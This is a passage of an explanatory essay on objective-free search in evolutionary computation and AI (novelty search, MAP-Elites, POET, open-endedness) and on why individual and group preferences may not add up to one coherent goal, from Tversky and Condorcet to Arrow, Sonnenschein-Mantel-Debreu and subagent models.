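Suppose that each candidate is a neural network that steers a robot through a maze. The designer first chooses how to describe a robot's behaviour, for example by the place where it stops when its time runs out. The program then repeats the following steps:

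1. It runs every robot in the population and records where each one stops.
2. It gives each robot a novelty score by comparing its stopping place with those of the rest of the population and of an *archive* of earlier robots.
3. It adds a robot to the archive if its novelty score is above a threshold.
4. It breeds the next generation from the robots with the highest novelty scores.

The program also checks whether any robot has reached the finish, but only so that it knows when to stop. The novelty score is the average distance to the nearest neighbours:

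$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $x$ is the new robot's behaviour, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$ are the $k$ most similar behaviours among the current population and the archive, and $\mathrm{dist}$ is the difference between two behaviours. The designer chooses $k$ and the distance measure.

Suppose earlier robots stopped 2, 3 and 4 metres from the start of a straight corridor, and the program scores each new robot by its average distance from its two nearest neighbours ($k = 2$). A robot that stops at 3.5 metres is half a metre from each neighbour, so it scores 0.5. One that stops at 9 metres is 5 and 6 metres from its neighbours, so it scores 5.5. Once the program has recorded that robot, a second one at 9 metres scores only 2.5, because its neighbours are now 0 and 5 metres away. After the program records the second, a third scores 0, although the corridor has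 not changed.

Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why a search for new behaviours need not try everything, which would take for ever. Huge numbers of different networks steer a robot to the same spot, so there are far fewer behaviours to explore than networks. The search also starts with small networks and lets mutations add parts, so simple behaviours tend to come before complicated ones. For a two-legged robot, the first new behaviours are different ways of falling over. After the search has found several of those, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

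### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with a search that rewarded each robot for stopping close to the finish. The robots had sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the finish, and the two searches differed only in how they scored the robots. In a medium maze, both searches succeeded in all 40 runs. Novelty search took about 18,000 robot trials on average, and the other search took about 56,000.

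The hard maze had a dead end close to the finish, and robots had to move away from the finish to reach it. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, while rewarding closeness to the finish solved it in 3 of 40 (a later passage in the paper gives 4). Choosing parents at random solved it 4 times, so rewarding closeness was no better than ignoring the score.

Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, repeated the comparison with 100 runs for each method and added two harder mazes. In their hard maze, robots under the direct reward soon scored around 260 out of 300, then stopped improving because they were stuck in the dead end.

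| Maze | Runs per method | Solved with novelty | Solved with direct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (Lehman and Stanley) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Hard (Lehman and Stanley) | 40 | 39 | 3 |
| Very hard (Gravina and colleagues) | 100 | 85 | 0 |
| Extremely hard (Gravina and colleagues) | 100 | 48 | 0 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed (Lehman and Stanley) | 100 | 5 | 2 |

Novelty search also did better with a simulated two-legged robot. Over 50 runs, the walkers it produced covered 4.0 metres in 15 seconds on average, compared with 2.9 metres when walkers were scored by distance. The best walker covered 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with distance scoring.

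These results show that a natural-looking objective can mislead a search. They don't show that every objective would, because this one rewarded straight-line closeness to the goal, ignoring the walls. If the score had measured the length of the remaining route, the dead end would have scored badly and a robot moving away from it would have scored better. But the programmer would have to know the way through the maze to calculate that score. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better than searching for an objective.

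### Larger spaces and the choice of measure

With two outer walls removed, novelty search succeeded in only 5% of runs, which was not significantly better than the direct reward (last row of the table). Robots could wander into the empty space outside the maze, where it is easy to stop somewhere new without learning anything about mazes. In the enclosed maze, the walls had partly substituted for a target by limiting the places where a robot could stop, one of which was the finish.

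Describing behaviour in more detail need not cause the same trouble. When Lehman and Stanley recorded 200 positions along each robot's route instead of only the last one, novelty search solved the enclosed maze about as easily as before. It also kept working when they divided the maze into four squares and counted all stopping places in one square as the same. It did much worse, solving the maze in 11 of 40 runs, when they described each robot only by its distance from the finish. Under that measure, a robot in the dead end counts the same as one equally far from the finish in a much more promising corridor.

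Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, explain that treating two candidates as the same helps when their descendants have similar prospects, because exploring both would waste effort. If their prospects differ, treating them as the same may cause the search to overlook the better one. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) warns that novelty search can perform poorly when the measure of behaviour includes features irrelevant to the task. For example, a search that counted the colours of the robots' lights as behaviour could fill its archive with robots that light up in new ways but never leave the start.

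Designers therefore need to know something about the task. Kistemaker and Whiteson say that designers must know which features of behaviour matter for success, but need not know how. Lehman and Stanley described robots by where they stopped because they cared about the robots reaching a place. *Agent Spaces* (2021) concludes that the exploration, the diversity and the final result all depend on the beliefs of the person who chooses the measure.

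### Whether novelty is an objective

Novelty search ranks its robots every generation, so it has an objective in the sense defined earlier. *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2022) describes it as a standard evolutionary algorithm in which a novelty measure replaces the usual score. *BR-NS* (2021) calls this measure a "novelty objective", and Lehman and Stanley say the search explicitly maximises novelty.

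The search lacks a fixed final target. In the corridor, stopping at 9 metres earned 5.5, then 2.5, then nothing, so no stopping place could remain the best for long. Stanley is right that such a search has no objective in the sense of a particular end result, but it does have a standard for choosing.

We can also apply the test of disturbance. If somebody erased all records of robots in one corner of the maze, stopping there would count as new again, and the search would tend to fill the gap. The search therefore behaves like a system with the goal of spreading robots over the maze. Moving the finish would not change the scores, so the search does not treat the finish as special.

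Lehman and Stanley suggest that natural evolution may be partly a passive kind of novelty search, in which organisms can differ in any way as long as they reproduce, though they note that there is no evidence that evolution explicitly searches for novelty. The comparison is useful, but the two processes differ in what they favour. In Rainey and Travisano's vials, rare types of bacteria became more common because they had less competition for resources. A mutant that differed from the others without getting more food or oxygen would have had no advantage, whereas novelty search might have ranked it first.

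### One scoring rule, four winners

A search can reward solutions for being both good and different. *AI-GAs* (2019) reports that such searches escape some dead ends but still tend to settle on one solution or a few variations of it. It suggests that they lack the local competition found in nature, where organisms compete mainly within their own niche. *Quality-diversity* algorithms add this kind of competition. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015.

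In MAP-Elites, the designer chooses a score and some features that divide the candidates into cells. Each cell holds only the highest-scoring candidate found so far with those features. The program repeatedly takes a candidate from one of the cells, mutates it, measures the result and finds the cell where it belongs. It keeps the new candidate if that cell is empty or holds one with a lower score.

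Suppose the score is how many metres a robot walks in 15 seconds, and the features are its weight and number of legs. Eight robots have taken the test.

| Cell | Distances walked | Robot kept |
|---|---|---|
| Light, two legs | 3 m and 5 m | 5 m |
| Light, four legs | 7 m and 9 m | 9 m |
| Heavy, two legs | 1 m and 2 m | 2 m |
| Heavy, four legs | 4 m and 6 m | 6 m |

A search for the single best walker would keep only the 9-metre robot. MAP-Elites keeps four different robots, although it chooses each one by the same rule, "further is better". It discards the robot that walked 7 metres and keeps one that walked only 2, because it compares each robot only with others in the same cell.

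One can even describe the whole process as maximising a single number, the sum of the four winners' distances. That sum is 22 metres, and if an empty cell counts as zero, each change the program makes raises it. So the search has an objective, even though it produces four very different robots.

The weaker winners can also lead to better robots. If a mutation makes the heavy two-legged robot much lighter and the new version walks 10 metres, it takes over the cell for light two-legged robots. The total rises to 27 metres, and the best walker now descends from the worst of the four winners. The program kept the heavy robot because it had reserved a cell for it, so nobody had to recognise its potential.

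MAP-Elites is more like the manager of the food hall than the still vial of bacteria, because the program maintains the variety its designer wanted, here in weight and number of legs. If somebody deletes the heavy two-legged robot, the next one of that kind takes the empty cell, even if it walks badly. If the designer had chosen only paint colour as a feature, the program might have produced the same robot in four colours.

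### POET and tasks that change

MAP-Elites uses the same cells and scoring rule throughout a run. In POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, the tasks change along with the solutions. The tasks are simulated obstacle courses with features such as gaps and stumps, and each course has its own two-legged walker.

The program trains each walker to get better at its own course. It occasionally creates new courses by mutating some of the existing ones. It rejects a new course that is too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and it prefers courses that differ from those it already has. It also tests walkers on one another's courses, and a walker that does better on a course than the one assigned to it replaces that walker.

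These exchanges apply the stepping-stone argument. A walker that shuffles along on flat ground may be unable to improve through small changes. A walker that learned to lift its feet on a course with stumps might do better when moved to the flat course, although nobody would have chosen stumps as training for flat ground.

Every POET walker has the explicit objective of doing well on its present course, but the program has no final course and no list of courses to complete. POET is closer to natural selection than novelty search is, because its candidates succeed by coping with surroundings that keep changing. People still decide what a course can contain and what counts as crossing it well.

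### Open-endedness for an observer

Success is hard to judge in a search with no final target. Producing new things forever is not enough, since a television with no signal never shows exactly the same pattern twice. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) excludes this case by defining a system as open-ended for a particular observer if what it produces is both *novel* and *learnable*.

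The observer sees the products one after another and tries to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be her error in predicting product $T$ when she has seen only the first $t$ products. The system is novel if, for a fixed $t$, there is always a product further ahead that she would predict less well:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more products always improves her prediction of a given later one:

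$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance. Suppose an engineering student studies the first ten aircraft designs in a series. Her errors in predicting the next three are 1, 2 and 3, so the designs are moving away from what she knows. If she had also studied the eleventh and twelfth, her error for the thirteenth would have been 1 instead of 3, so she can learn from the designs even though they keep surprising her.

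The television fails the test of novelty because, once a viewer knows that the pattern is random, later patterns are no less predictable on average than earlier ones. If somebody keeps switching the set to unrelated new channels, the viewer sees new things but can't use the old channels to predict the next one, so that system fails the test of learnability.

Whether a system counts as open-ended can depend on the observer. Hughes and colleagues say that a mouse might find aircraft designs new but be unable to learn from them, while a superintelligent alien might understand them all and find nothing new. It can also depend on the period considered. AdA, an AI agent, trains in a simulated world on a changing selection from 25 billion possible tasks. Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only for about a month, after which its new abilities start to level off because the range of tasks and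 the size of its neural network are both limited.

Their definition is far from Stanley's idea of a search without an objective. It includes AlphaGo, the program that learned to beat the best human players at the board game Go, because AlphaGo kept finding strategies that were new to experts and that experts could learn from. Yet AlphaGo had a simple, fixed objective, which was to win. It played against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did, and winning kept requiring new strategies.

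This definition therefore helps us ask whether a process keeps producing things that interest someone, but we can't use it to determine whether the process has a goal. It is also strict, since one extra product that taught the observer nothing would break the learnability rule. Human technology would probably fail the definition at some point for any real person, if only because people forget. Hughes and colleagues mention this problem and observe that people keep technology learnable by compressing what they know.

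### Archives with explicit scores

Recent AI systems borrow from this work but still use objectives. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models propose changes to computer programs, and an automatic test supplied by the user runs and scores each new program. The system keeps a database of high-scoring programs that also preserves some variety, and it shows earlier programs to the language models as material for the next round. Its designers drew on MAP-Elites, among other methods.

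The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers including Clune also presented in 2025, applies a similar method to an AI agent that writes software. The agent edits its own code, and the system scores each new version on programming problems. The system archives weaker versions as well as the current best, and any of them can become the parent of a new version. It is more likely to choose versions with high scores and versions with few descendants.

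Both systems have a clear goal, which is to raise an explicit score. Their designers keep a varied archive because they accept much of the stepping-stone argument. A program that scores poorly today may be two changes away from one that outscores the current best. Variety here is a means to a high score, whereas novelty search rewards variety itself. Hughes and colleagues go further and argue that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended.

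Earle and colleagues instead ran a search without an explicit objective. They rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its human visitors with AI models that can interpret images. The models chose parents, published pictures, gave them titles and continued from one another's work, with little guidance about what to look for. When the models could decide how long to continue, they published quickly and stopped, so the researchers made each session last 20 generations.

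The AI models also produced a car, but in smaller steps. Its ancestors were an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament, whereas the human car came from a face, an eye and a frog. Earle and colleagues judge the human collection more evocative and diverse, and they tried several measures to find out why. The models' collections differed surprisingly little from collections produced by random choices.

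| Who chose | Match to common objects | Spread of appearance | Spread of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| AI models, standard set-up | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| AI models with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |

A higher number is better in each column. The standard models made more recognisable objects than chance did, but their pictures covered almost the same range. Removing the target was not enough to reproduce what human visitors achieved. Replacing a quarter of the models' choices with random ones widened the range somewhat, and giving them a pool of 1,000 different personalities widened it more.

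Part of that extra range was worthless, because the collections with many personalities also contained more nondescript and noisy pictures. Strange pictures and pointless ones can both raise a measure of spread, so someone still has to decide which are worth keeping. Picbreeder's visitors made that decision thousands of times, without having to agree with one another.

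## Why people's preferences do not add up to one goal

Picbreeder's visitors could all follow their own taste because the site could keep every picture they liked. If it had kept only one, they would have needed a way to turn thousands of tastes into a single choice. Societies often face that problem. A country has one tax code, and a new motorway can take only one route through a valley, even if residents prefer different routes.

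People's preferences may not add up to one goal because people want different things, because one person's choices conflict, or because the method of combining preferences creates a conflict that no individual had. Preferences are *coherent* if they fit one stable ranking of outcomes, with no cycles. A group's preferences can be incoherent even if each member's preferences are coherent.

A group whose members disagree can still rank its options coherently. Suppose one sister wants to spend the family holiday by the sea and the other wants the mountains. The family still has a coherent ranking if the elder sister always decides, or if both score every destination out of ten and add up the scores. Different tastes explain why the sisters go to different places when they travel separately, and help to explain a city's variety of restaurants, but they don't explain why a group that decides together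 would contradict itself.

### Tversky's gambles

One person's preferences can contradict each other. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. If two candidates' scores differ by 3 points or less, she chooses the more experienced one. Suppose Amy scores 120 and has six years' experience, Beth scores 123 and has four, and Cara scores 126 and has two. The employer prefers Amy to Beth and Beth to Cara, because those score differences are too small to count. But Cara scores 6 points higher than Amy, so the employer prefers Cara to Amy. Each choice is sensible, but no ranking of the candidates fits all three. Her preferences are *intransitive*, which means she can prefer one option to a second and the second to a third without preferring the first to the third.

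Tversky built five gambles to bring out the same pattern.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10 in 24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He printed the prizes as figures but showed the chances only as black sectors on a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. He tried the task on 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who seemed prone to cycles. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times.

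One student chose option a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight students had such cycles in their majority choices, and the pattern was statistically significant in Tversky's test for five of those six. Afterwards the students were almost certain that their preferences had been transitive.

How often the cycles appeared depended on the design of the gambles. When Tversky gave the gambles to another 36 students, 13 showed the pattern he had screened for. Only 6 did when he made the differences in probability larger and so harder to ignore.

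### One person as a committee

A person's preferences can look cyclic when they change from day to day. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week. She chooses the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, and chooses the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni centre just as often. When the student wonders whether his adviser is rational, she explains that she teaches in a different building on each of the three days and always picks the nearer place. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, and the cycle appears only when the student pools her choices across days.

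Regenwetter and his colleagues therefore tested a weaker claim, which is that a person always has some transitive ranking but may have a different one each time. This still restricts the choices. If someone picks x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time, both preferences must hold together at least 80% of the time, and on those occasions x also beats z. Someone who picked x over z only 70% of the time would fail. In general, where $P_{xy}$ is the probability of choosing x over y,

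$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1$$

By this standard, little of Tversky's evidence remains. Six of his eight students broke the inequality somewhere, but only one did so by more than chance would easily explain. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each made 818 choices, including some among new gambles and prizes such as film rentals and coffees. Only one student broke the inequality significantly, and not in the choices among prizes.

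Passing this test does not show that a person's preferences are transitive. One of Tversky's students said he chose the higher prize when two gambles were close and the better odds when they were far apart. This is the employer's rule, which produces cycles, yet his choices pass the test. A theory that lets people draw a new ranking at random before every choice can fit a lot of behaviour. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts this approach with another way of analysing the same kind of data.

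Later work has not settled how common Tversky's intransitive pattern is. *Risky decision making* reports that several attempts to replicate it failed. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found many people whose majority choices formed cycles, as Tversky's theory predicts. But the adviser's majority choices also form a cycle, so such cycles are weak evidence that anyone prefers x to y, y to z and z to x at the same time.

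The adviser has no fixed ranking of meeting places, but she does have the goal of a short walk. An observer who records only the places will miss this goal, much as one who records only the cheese will miss that a mouse is searching for its nest.

### What shopping baskets reveal

Economists can test ordinary purchases as well as laboratory gambles. Suppose that in May tea costs £2 a packet and coffee £1, and a shopper spends £15 on six packets of tea and three of coffee. In June tea costs £1 and coffee £2, and she spends £15 on three packets of tea and six of coffee. In each month she could have bought the other month's basket for £12, so her May choice suggests that she prefers the May basket and her June choice suggests that she prefers the June one.

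Economists call the rule she broke the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*. If a shopper's purchases rank one basket above another, directly or through a chain of other baskets, she must never buy the lower-ranked basket when the higher-ranked one would have cost less. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases obeys this rule if and only if it fits some utility function in which more is always better. Without the condition that more is always better, any set of purchases would fit some utility function.

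Afriat also proposed a score for people who break the rule. It is the largest fraction to which one can shrink every budget without leaving any contradictions, so a consistent shopper scores 1. Our shopper scores 0.8, because each time she could have bought the other basket for 80% of what she spent.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) asked 1,182 Dutch adults to make 25 decisions each. Participants divided points between two accounts at varying rates of exchange, and a random draw decided which account would pay. Their average score for consistency was 0.881, where 1 means perfectly consistent choices. Households had 15–19% more wealth when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after accounting for income and education.

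In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on the idea that consistency is a general ability to decide well. They measured the consistency of the same people in two settings. They gave 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain 22 investment decisions, then applied Afriat's test to two years of their meat and vegetable purchases.

| | Investment decisions | Supermarket purchases |
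|---|---|---|
| Fully consistent people | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Average score | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Simulated random choosers who scored over 0.9 | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| People who clearly beat their own shuffled choices | 77% | 23% |

The average scores in the two settings are almost equal, but a person's score in one did not help predict their score in the other. The supermarket figure is also less impressive given the last row. Chen and colleagues kept each customer's monthly budgets and prices fixed and shuffled the customer's spending shares across months. Most customers' real purchases were not clearly more consistent than the shuffled ones. Someone who spends about the same share on meat every month will probably score well however the shares are shuffled, whether or not she is responding to prices.

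Some of the supermarket customers' inconsistency may also resemble the adviser's. The researchers found that the season, the time of day and discounts all affected how consistent the purchases were. A customer who wants stew in winter and salad in summer can break Afriat's rule without making a mistake.

Choices that earn a high score can still be unwise. Choi and colleagues point out that a person who always puts every point into the same account is perfectly consistent, even when the other account offers more for the same points and is just as likely to pay. But the scores suggest that one ranking fits most people's choices fairly well, at least within one setting. So inconsistency in individuals does not fully explain why groups lack a single goal, and the worst difficulties arise even if everybody scores 1.

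### Condorcet's cycle

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, found such a difficulty in majority voting in 1785. Suppose three councillors have money for one project.

| Councillor | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | library | park | pool |
| Bo | park | pool | library |
| Cy | pool | library | park |

Ada and Cy prefer the library to the park. Ada and Bo prefer the park to the pool. Bo and Cy prefer the pool to the library. So the majority's preferences form a cycle, although no individual councillor's do. The adviser's pooled choices formed a cycle for the same reason, because her Monday, Wednesday and Friday rankings are related in the same way as Ada's, Bo's and Cy's.

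If the council votes on two projects and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the order of the votes decides the result.

| First vote | Winner | Opponent in the final vote | Project built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library or park | library | pool | pool |
| Park or pool | park | library | library |
| Pool or library | pool | park | park |

The project left out of the first vote always wins, so a chair who wants the pool can get it by proposing a first vote between the library and the park.

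Councillors can change the result by looking ahead, but it still depends on the order of the votes. In the first row, Ada can see that if the library wins the first vote, it will lose to the pool, which she likes least. If she votes for the park instead, the park wins the first vote and then beats the pool. When all three councillors reason like this, each order still produces a different project, so a chair who knows how they reason can get any of the three by choosing the order.

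Some disagreements cannot produce a cycle. If the council is choosing how much to spend, and every councillor prefers amounts closer to his or her own ideal, the middle councillor's ideal beats every other amount in a majority vote. The economist Duncan Black showed this in the 1940s. The choice between the library, the park and the pool produces a cycle because the councillors do not see the three options as lying on a single scale.

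### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps the fault lies with majority voting, and a better method would always produce a coherent ranking. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method can do so under conditions that look modest. In the form that textbooks now use, the theorem concerns methods that take each person's ranking of three or more options and produce a ranking for the group. If the group has a finite number of members, and at least two, no method can meet all of these conditions:

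- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always ranks all the options, without cycles.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- The group's ranking of x against y depends only on how its members rank those two options.
- There is no dictator, whose strict preferences the group follows whatever the others want.

Voting on pairs of options breaks the rule against cycles, and other familiar methods break a different condition. Suppose five people rank three candidates, and each ballot gives 2 points to the first, 1 to the second and none to the third. Three people rank them Khan, Lee, Moss, and two rank them Lee, Moss, Khan. Lee wins with 7 points, Khan gets 6 and Moss gets 2. If Moss withdraws, Khan beats Lee by three votes to two. The group's ranking of Khan and Lee has reversed because the last-placed candidate withdrew, even though nobody changed their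 mind about the other two.

Arrow's result allows a group to have a coherent ranking when its members' opinions happen to fit together, as they do on the council's spending. The theorem only rules out a method that guarantees coherence for every possible combination of opinions while meeting the other conditions. It also applies only to methods that use rankings alone. The sisters who scored destinations out of ten gave more information than that, and adding scores always produces a ranking. But somebody has to decide that one sister's seven means as much as the other's, and a sister who exaggerates will get her way more often.

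### McKelvey and the power of the chair

The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that a chair can exploit cycles to move from any proposal to any other through a series of majority votes. His result applies when proposals differ in at least two respects, such as spending on roads and spending on schools, and each voter prefers proposals closer to their own ideal. The exception is when those ideals are balanced in a very special way around one point.

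Dividing money is a simpler example of how bad the final outcome can be. Ada, Bo and Cy have £30 each, and each votes for any proposal that would give them more than they have now.

| Step | Ada | Bo | Cy | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £30 | £30 | £30 | |
| First proposal | £31 | £31 | £0 | Ada and Bo |
| Second proposal | £0 | £32 | £1 | Bo and Cy |
| Third proposal | £1 | £0 | £2 | Ada and Cy |

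Every proposal wins by two votes to one, and at the end all three people are poorer than they were at the start.

The trick works only if the chair knows what everyone wants and controls which proposals reach a vote. The voters must not look ahead, and nobody else may propose going back to £30 each, which all three would support. Real councils have rules about who may propose what, so McKelvey's theorem is better evidence of which outcomes majority preferences allow than of what councils usually do.

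Control of the agenda also affects what an observer can infer from a group's decisions. Suppose a council approves a series of projects that all benefit one district. The council seems to want to help that district, but the councillors may have no such aim, and the chair who chose the proposals may simply live there. If a new chair with other interests takes over, the council will appear to change its goal even though no councillor's preferences have changed.

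### When rational buyers add up to an irrational one

Buyers in a market do not need to agree, so Ann can buy tea and Ben can buy coffee without a vote. Even if each buyer is consistent, the market as a whole may not behave like one consistent buyer, though much economic reasoning treats it as a single "consumer".

Suppose Ann spends all her money on tea and Ben spends all his on coffee. Ann works for a tea merchant and earns more when tea is expensive, and Ben works for a coffee roaster and earns more when coffee is expensive. In May, tea costs £2 a packet and coffee £1. Ann has £12 and Ben has £3, so together they buy six packets of tea and three of coffee. In June the two prices swap, and so do the two incomes, so they buy three packets of tea and six of coffee. Their combined purchases match those of the shopper who contradicted herself. Ann and Ben each score a perfect 1 on Afriat's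 test, but together they score 0.8.

Three economists, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu, showed in the early 1970s that this is no freak. Let $p$ be the list of all prices and $z(p)$ the market's *excess demand*, which is how much more of each good people want to have than they already own. If every consumer is rational and spends what he or she has, $z$ must satisfy

$$z(\lambda p) = z(p) \quad\text{for } \lambda > 0, \qquad p \cdot z(p) = 0$$

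The first equation means that doubling every price leaves excess demand unchanged, because it also doubles the value of what people have to sell. The second means that the total value of what people want to buy equals the total value of what they want to sell. Excess demand is also continuous, so a tiny change in prices does not make it jump. The theorem is that rationality implies almost nothing more. For any function with these three properties, there is a group of rational consumers whose combined excess demand matches it exactly, as long as no price gets too close to zero. The group needs no more consumers than there are goods.

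Demand for a good may rise with its price even if every buyer is rational. Supply may equal demand at several different sets of prices. Even if prices rise for scarce goods and fall for plentiful ones, after a disturbance they may settle at new levels or never settle. A market may therefore fail the tests of persistence and plasticity even if everyone in it passes them.

The theorem shows what can happen with some collection of consumers, which may not resemble real ones. It also assumes that the observer sees only prices and totals. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that an observer who also knows each person's income can rule out some combinations of prices and totals if consumers are rational. In the example, anyone who could see Ann's and Ben's incomes would soon understand their joint purchases.

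### Singles and couples

Economists can check whether this problem matters in practice by studying households. In *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, Browning and Chiappori (1998) used Canadian surveys of household spending to test whether couples and people living alone bought things as one decision-maker would.

One of their tests compares two effects of prices. Suppose the price of tea rises by a penny, and a shopper gets just enough money to make up for the loss. She may then buy a little more coffee. If she maximises one utility function, a penny rise in the price of coffee, with the same kind of compensation, must increase her purchases of tea by the same amount. The data for people living alone were compatible with this equality, but the data for couples were not.

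Couples also failed a test of *income pooling*, because which partner had earned the money affected what they bought. If a couple had one set of preferences and one budget, its purchases would depend on its total income, regardless of who earned it.

Browning and Chiappori then tried a weaker assumption, that the partners have separate preferences but reach *efficient* outcomes, where no change could make one better off without harming the other. Such a couple can still break the rule about tea and coffee, but only through one effect, which is that a change in prices may shift the balance of power between the partners. Preston (2000) gives the general result for a household of $k$ members. The household's table of compensated price effects must be the sum of a symmetric table, as for one person, and another of rank $k-1$, which roughly means one extra source of variation for each additional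 member.

The couples passed this test. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, both for couples and for people living alone, because noisy data can hide a violation. But general confusion does not easily explain why people living alone looked like single decision-makers while couples looked like two decision-makers with a working arrangement.

### Planners that fit after the event

Other results seem to point the opposite way. In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi showed that, under standard assumptions, the outcome of a competitive market is the one that a planner would choose to maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

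$$W = \sum_i \lambda_i\, u_i(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is what person $i$ consumes, $u_i$ is that person's utility and $\lambda_i$ is the weight the planner gives that utility. The weight is large for people who gain little utility from an extra pound, usually the rich.

If Ann's utility is the logarithm of her tea and Ben's is the logarithm of his coffee, a planner can match their purchases by weighting each person's utility by their income. In May, a planner with £15 to spend who gives Ann a weight of 12 and Ben a weight of 3 buys six packets of tea and three of coffee, just as they did. In June, the weights must be 3 and 12, and the planner buys three packets of tea and six of coffee. No planner with fixed weights matches their purchases in both months.

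Negishi's result is therefore compatible with the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem. In each situation the market maximises some weighted sum of people's utilities, but one has to know the outcome to find the weights, and they may change when prices or incomes do. The robot's utility function was also written after observing its behaviour, but Negishi's claim has more content. It requires that nobody can influence prices alone, that people's consumption affects only themselves, and that each person gains less and less from consuming more. If a factory's smoke ruins its neighbours' washing, the market will usually waste something, and then no set of weights fits the outcome. When these conditions hold, Negishi's result guarantees efficiency, the property that Browning and Chiappori looked for in couples.

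To treat a market as one buyer whose preferences stay the same, we need something much stronger. W. M. Gorman found the condition in 1953. Person $i$'s purchases must take the form

$$x_i = a_i(p) + b(p)\, m_i$$

where $m_i$ is income. People may differ in $a_i$, so one may always want more tea than another. But $b$ has no subscript, which means that everyone, rich or poor, must spend an extra pound in the same way. Moving money from one person to another then leaves total purchases unchanged, and the totals depend only on prices and total income.

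Ann and Ben fail this condition because one spends every extra pound on tea and the other spends it on coffee. If they had different favourite drinks but each split every extra pound evenly between tea and coffee, shifting income from one person to the other would not change the total they buy of either drink. Gorman's condition may be a tolerable approximation for people with similar incomes and habits, but it is implausible for a whole country, where poor and rich families spend an extra hundred pounds very differently.

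The economist Paul Samuelson pointed out in 1956 that a family also behaves like a single buyer if it keeps redistributing income among its members to maximise a fixed measure of the family's welfare. The members can have any ordinary preferences, however different. But someone has to do the redistributing, or the members have to agree on it, and the failure of income pooling suggests that the Canadian couples were not redistributing income this way.

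### Subagents that trade

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his 2019 post *Why Subagents?* that even without a utility function, a market can avoid being led round a cycle of trades and charged at every step. A common argument holds that an agent without a utility function will waste resources in this way. Wentworth suggested modelling some systems, possibly including people, as committees of *subagents* that each have coherent preferences and can each veto a change.

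Suppose Ann and Ben own a flat together and will swap homes only if both agree. Both would rather have a seaside cottage or a mountain cabin than the flat, but Ann prefers the cottage and Ben prefers the cabin. They will accept whichever is offered first and then refuse to swap it for the other. They never trade their way back to a home they gave up, so nobody can exploit them in the way the argument describes.

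Their refusals show that, as a pair, they have no ranking of the cottage against the cabin. This is different from indifference, because someone who was indifferent would accept the cabin plus £100 in place of the cottage, and Ann may still refuse. Which home they end up with depends on which offer came first, so two couples with identical tastes can end up in different homes.

This model requires every subagent to have a veto, which majority voting does not provide. Ada, Bo and Cy would have kept their £30 each if any one of them could have blocked a proposal. The drawback of a veto is that the group keeps whatever it has unless a change suits everyone.

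Wentworth later argued, with David Lorell in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), that this arrangement may not last, because subagents can often gain by agreeing in advance to give up some vetoes. Suppose one of two offers will arrive, with equal probability. One would raise Ben's utility by 10 and lower Ann's by 2, and the other would raise Ann's by 10 and lower Ben's by 2. If both keep their vetoes, whoever would lose from the offer blocks it, and neither gains anything. If they promise beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each gains 4 on average. After enough promises of this sort, the pair acts like a single agent that maximises a fixed combination of their utilities.

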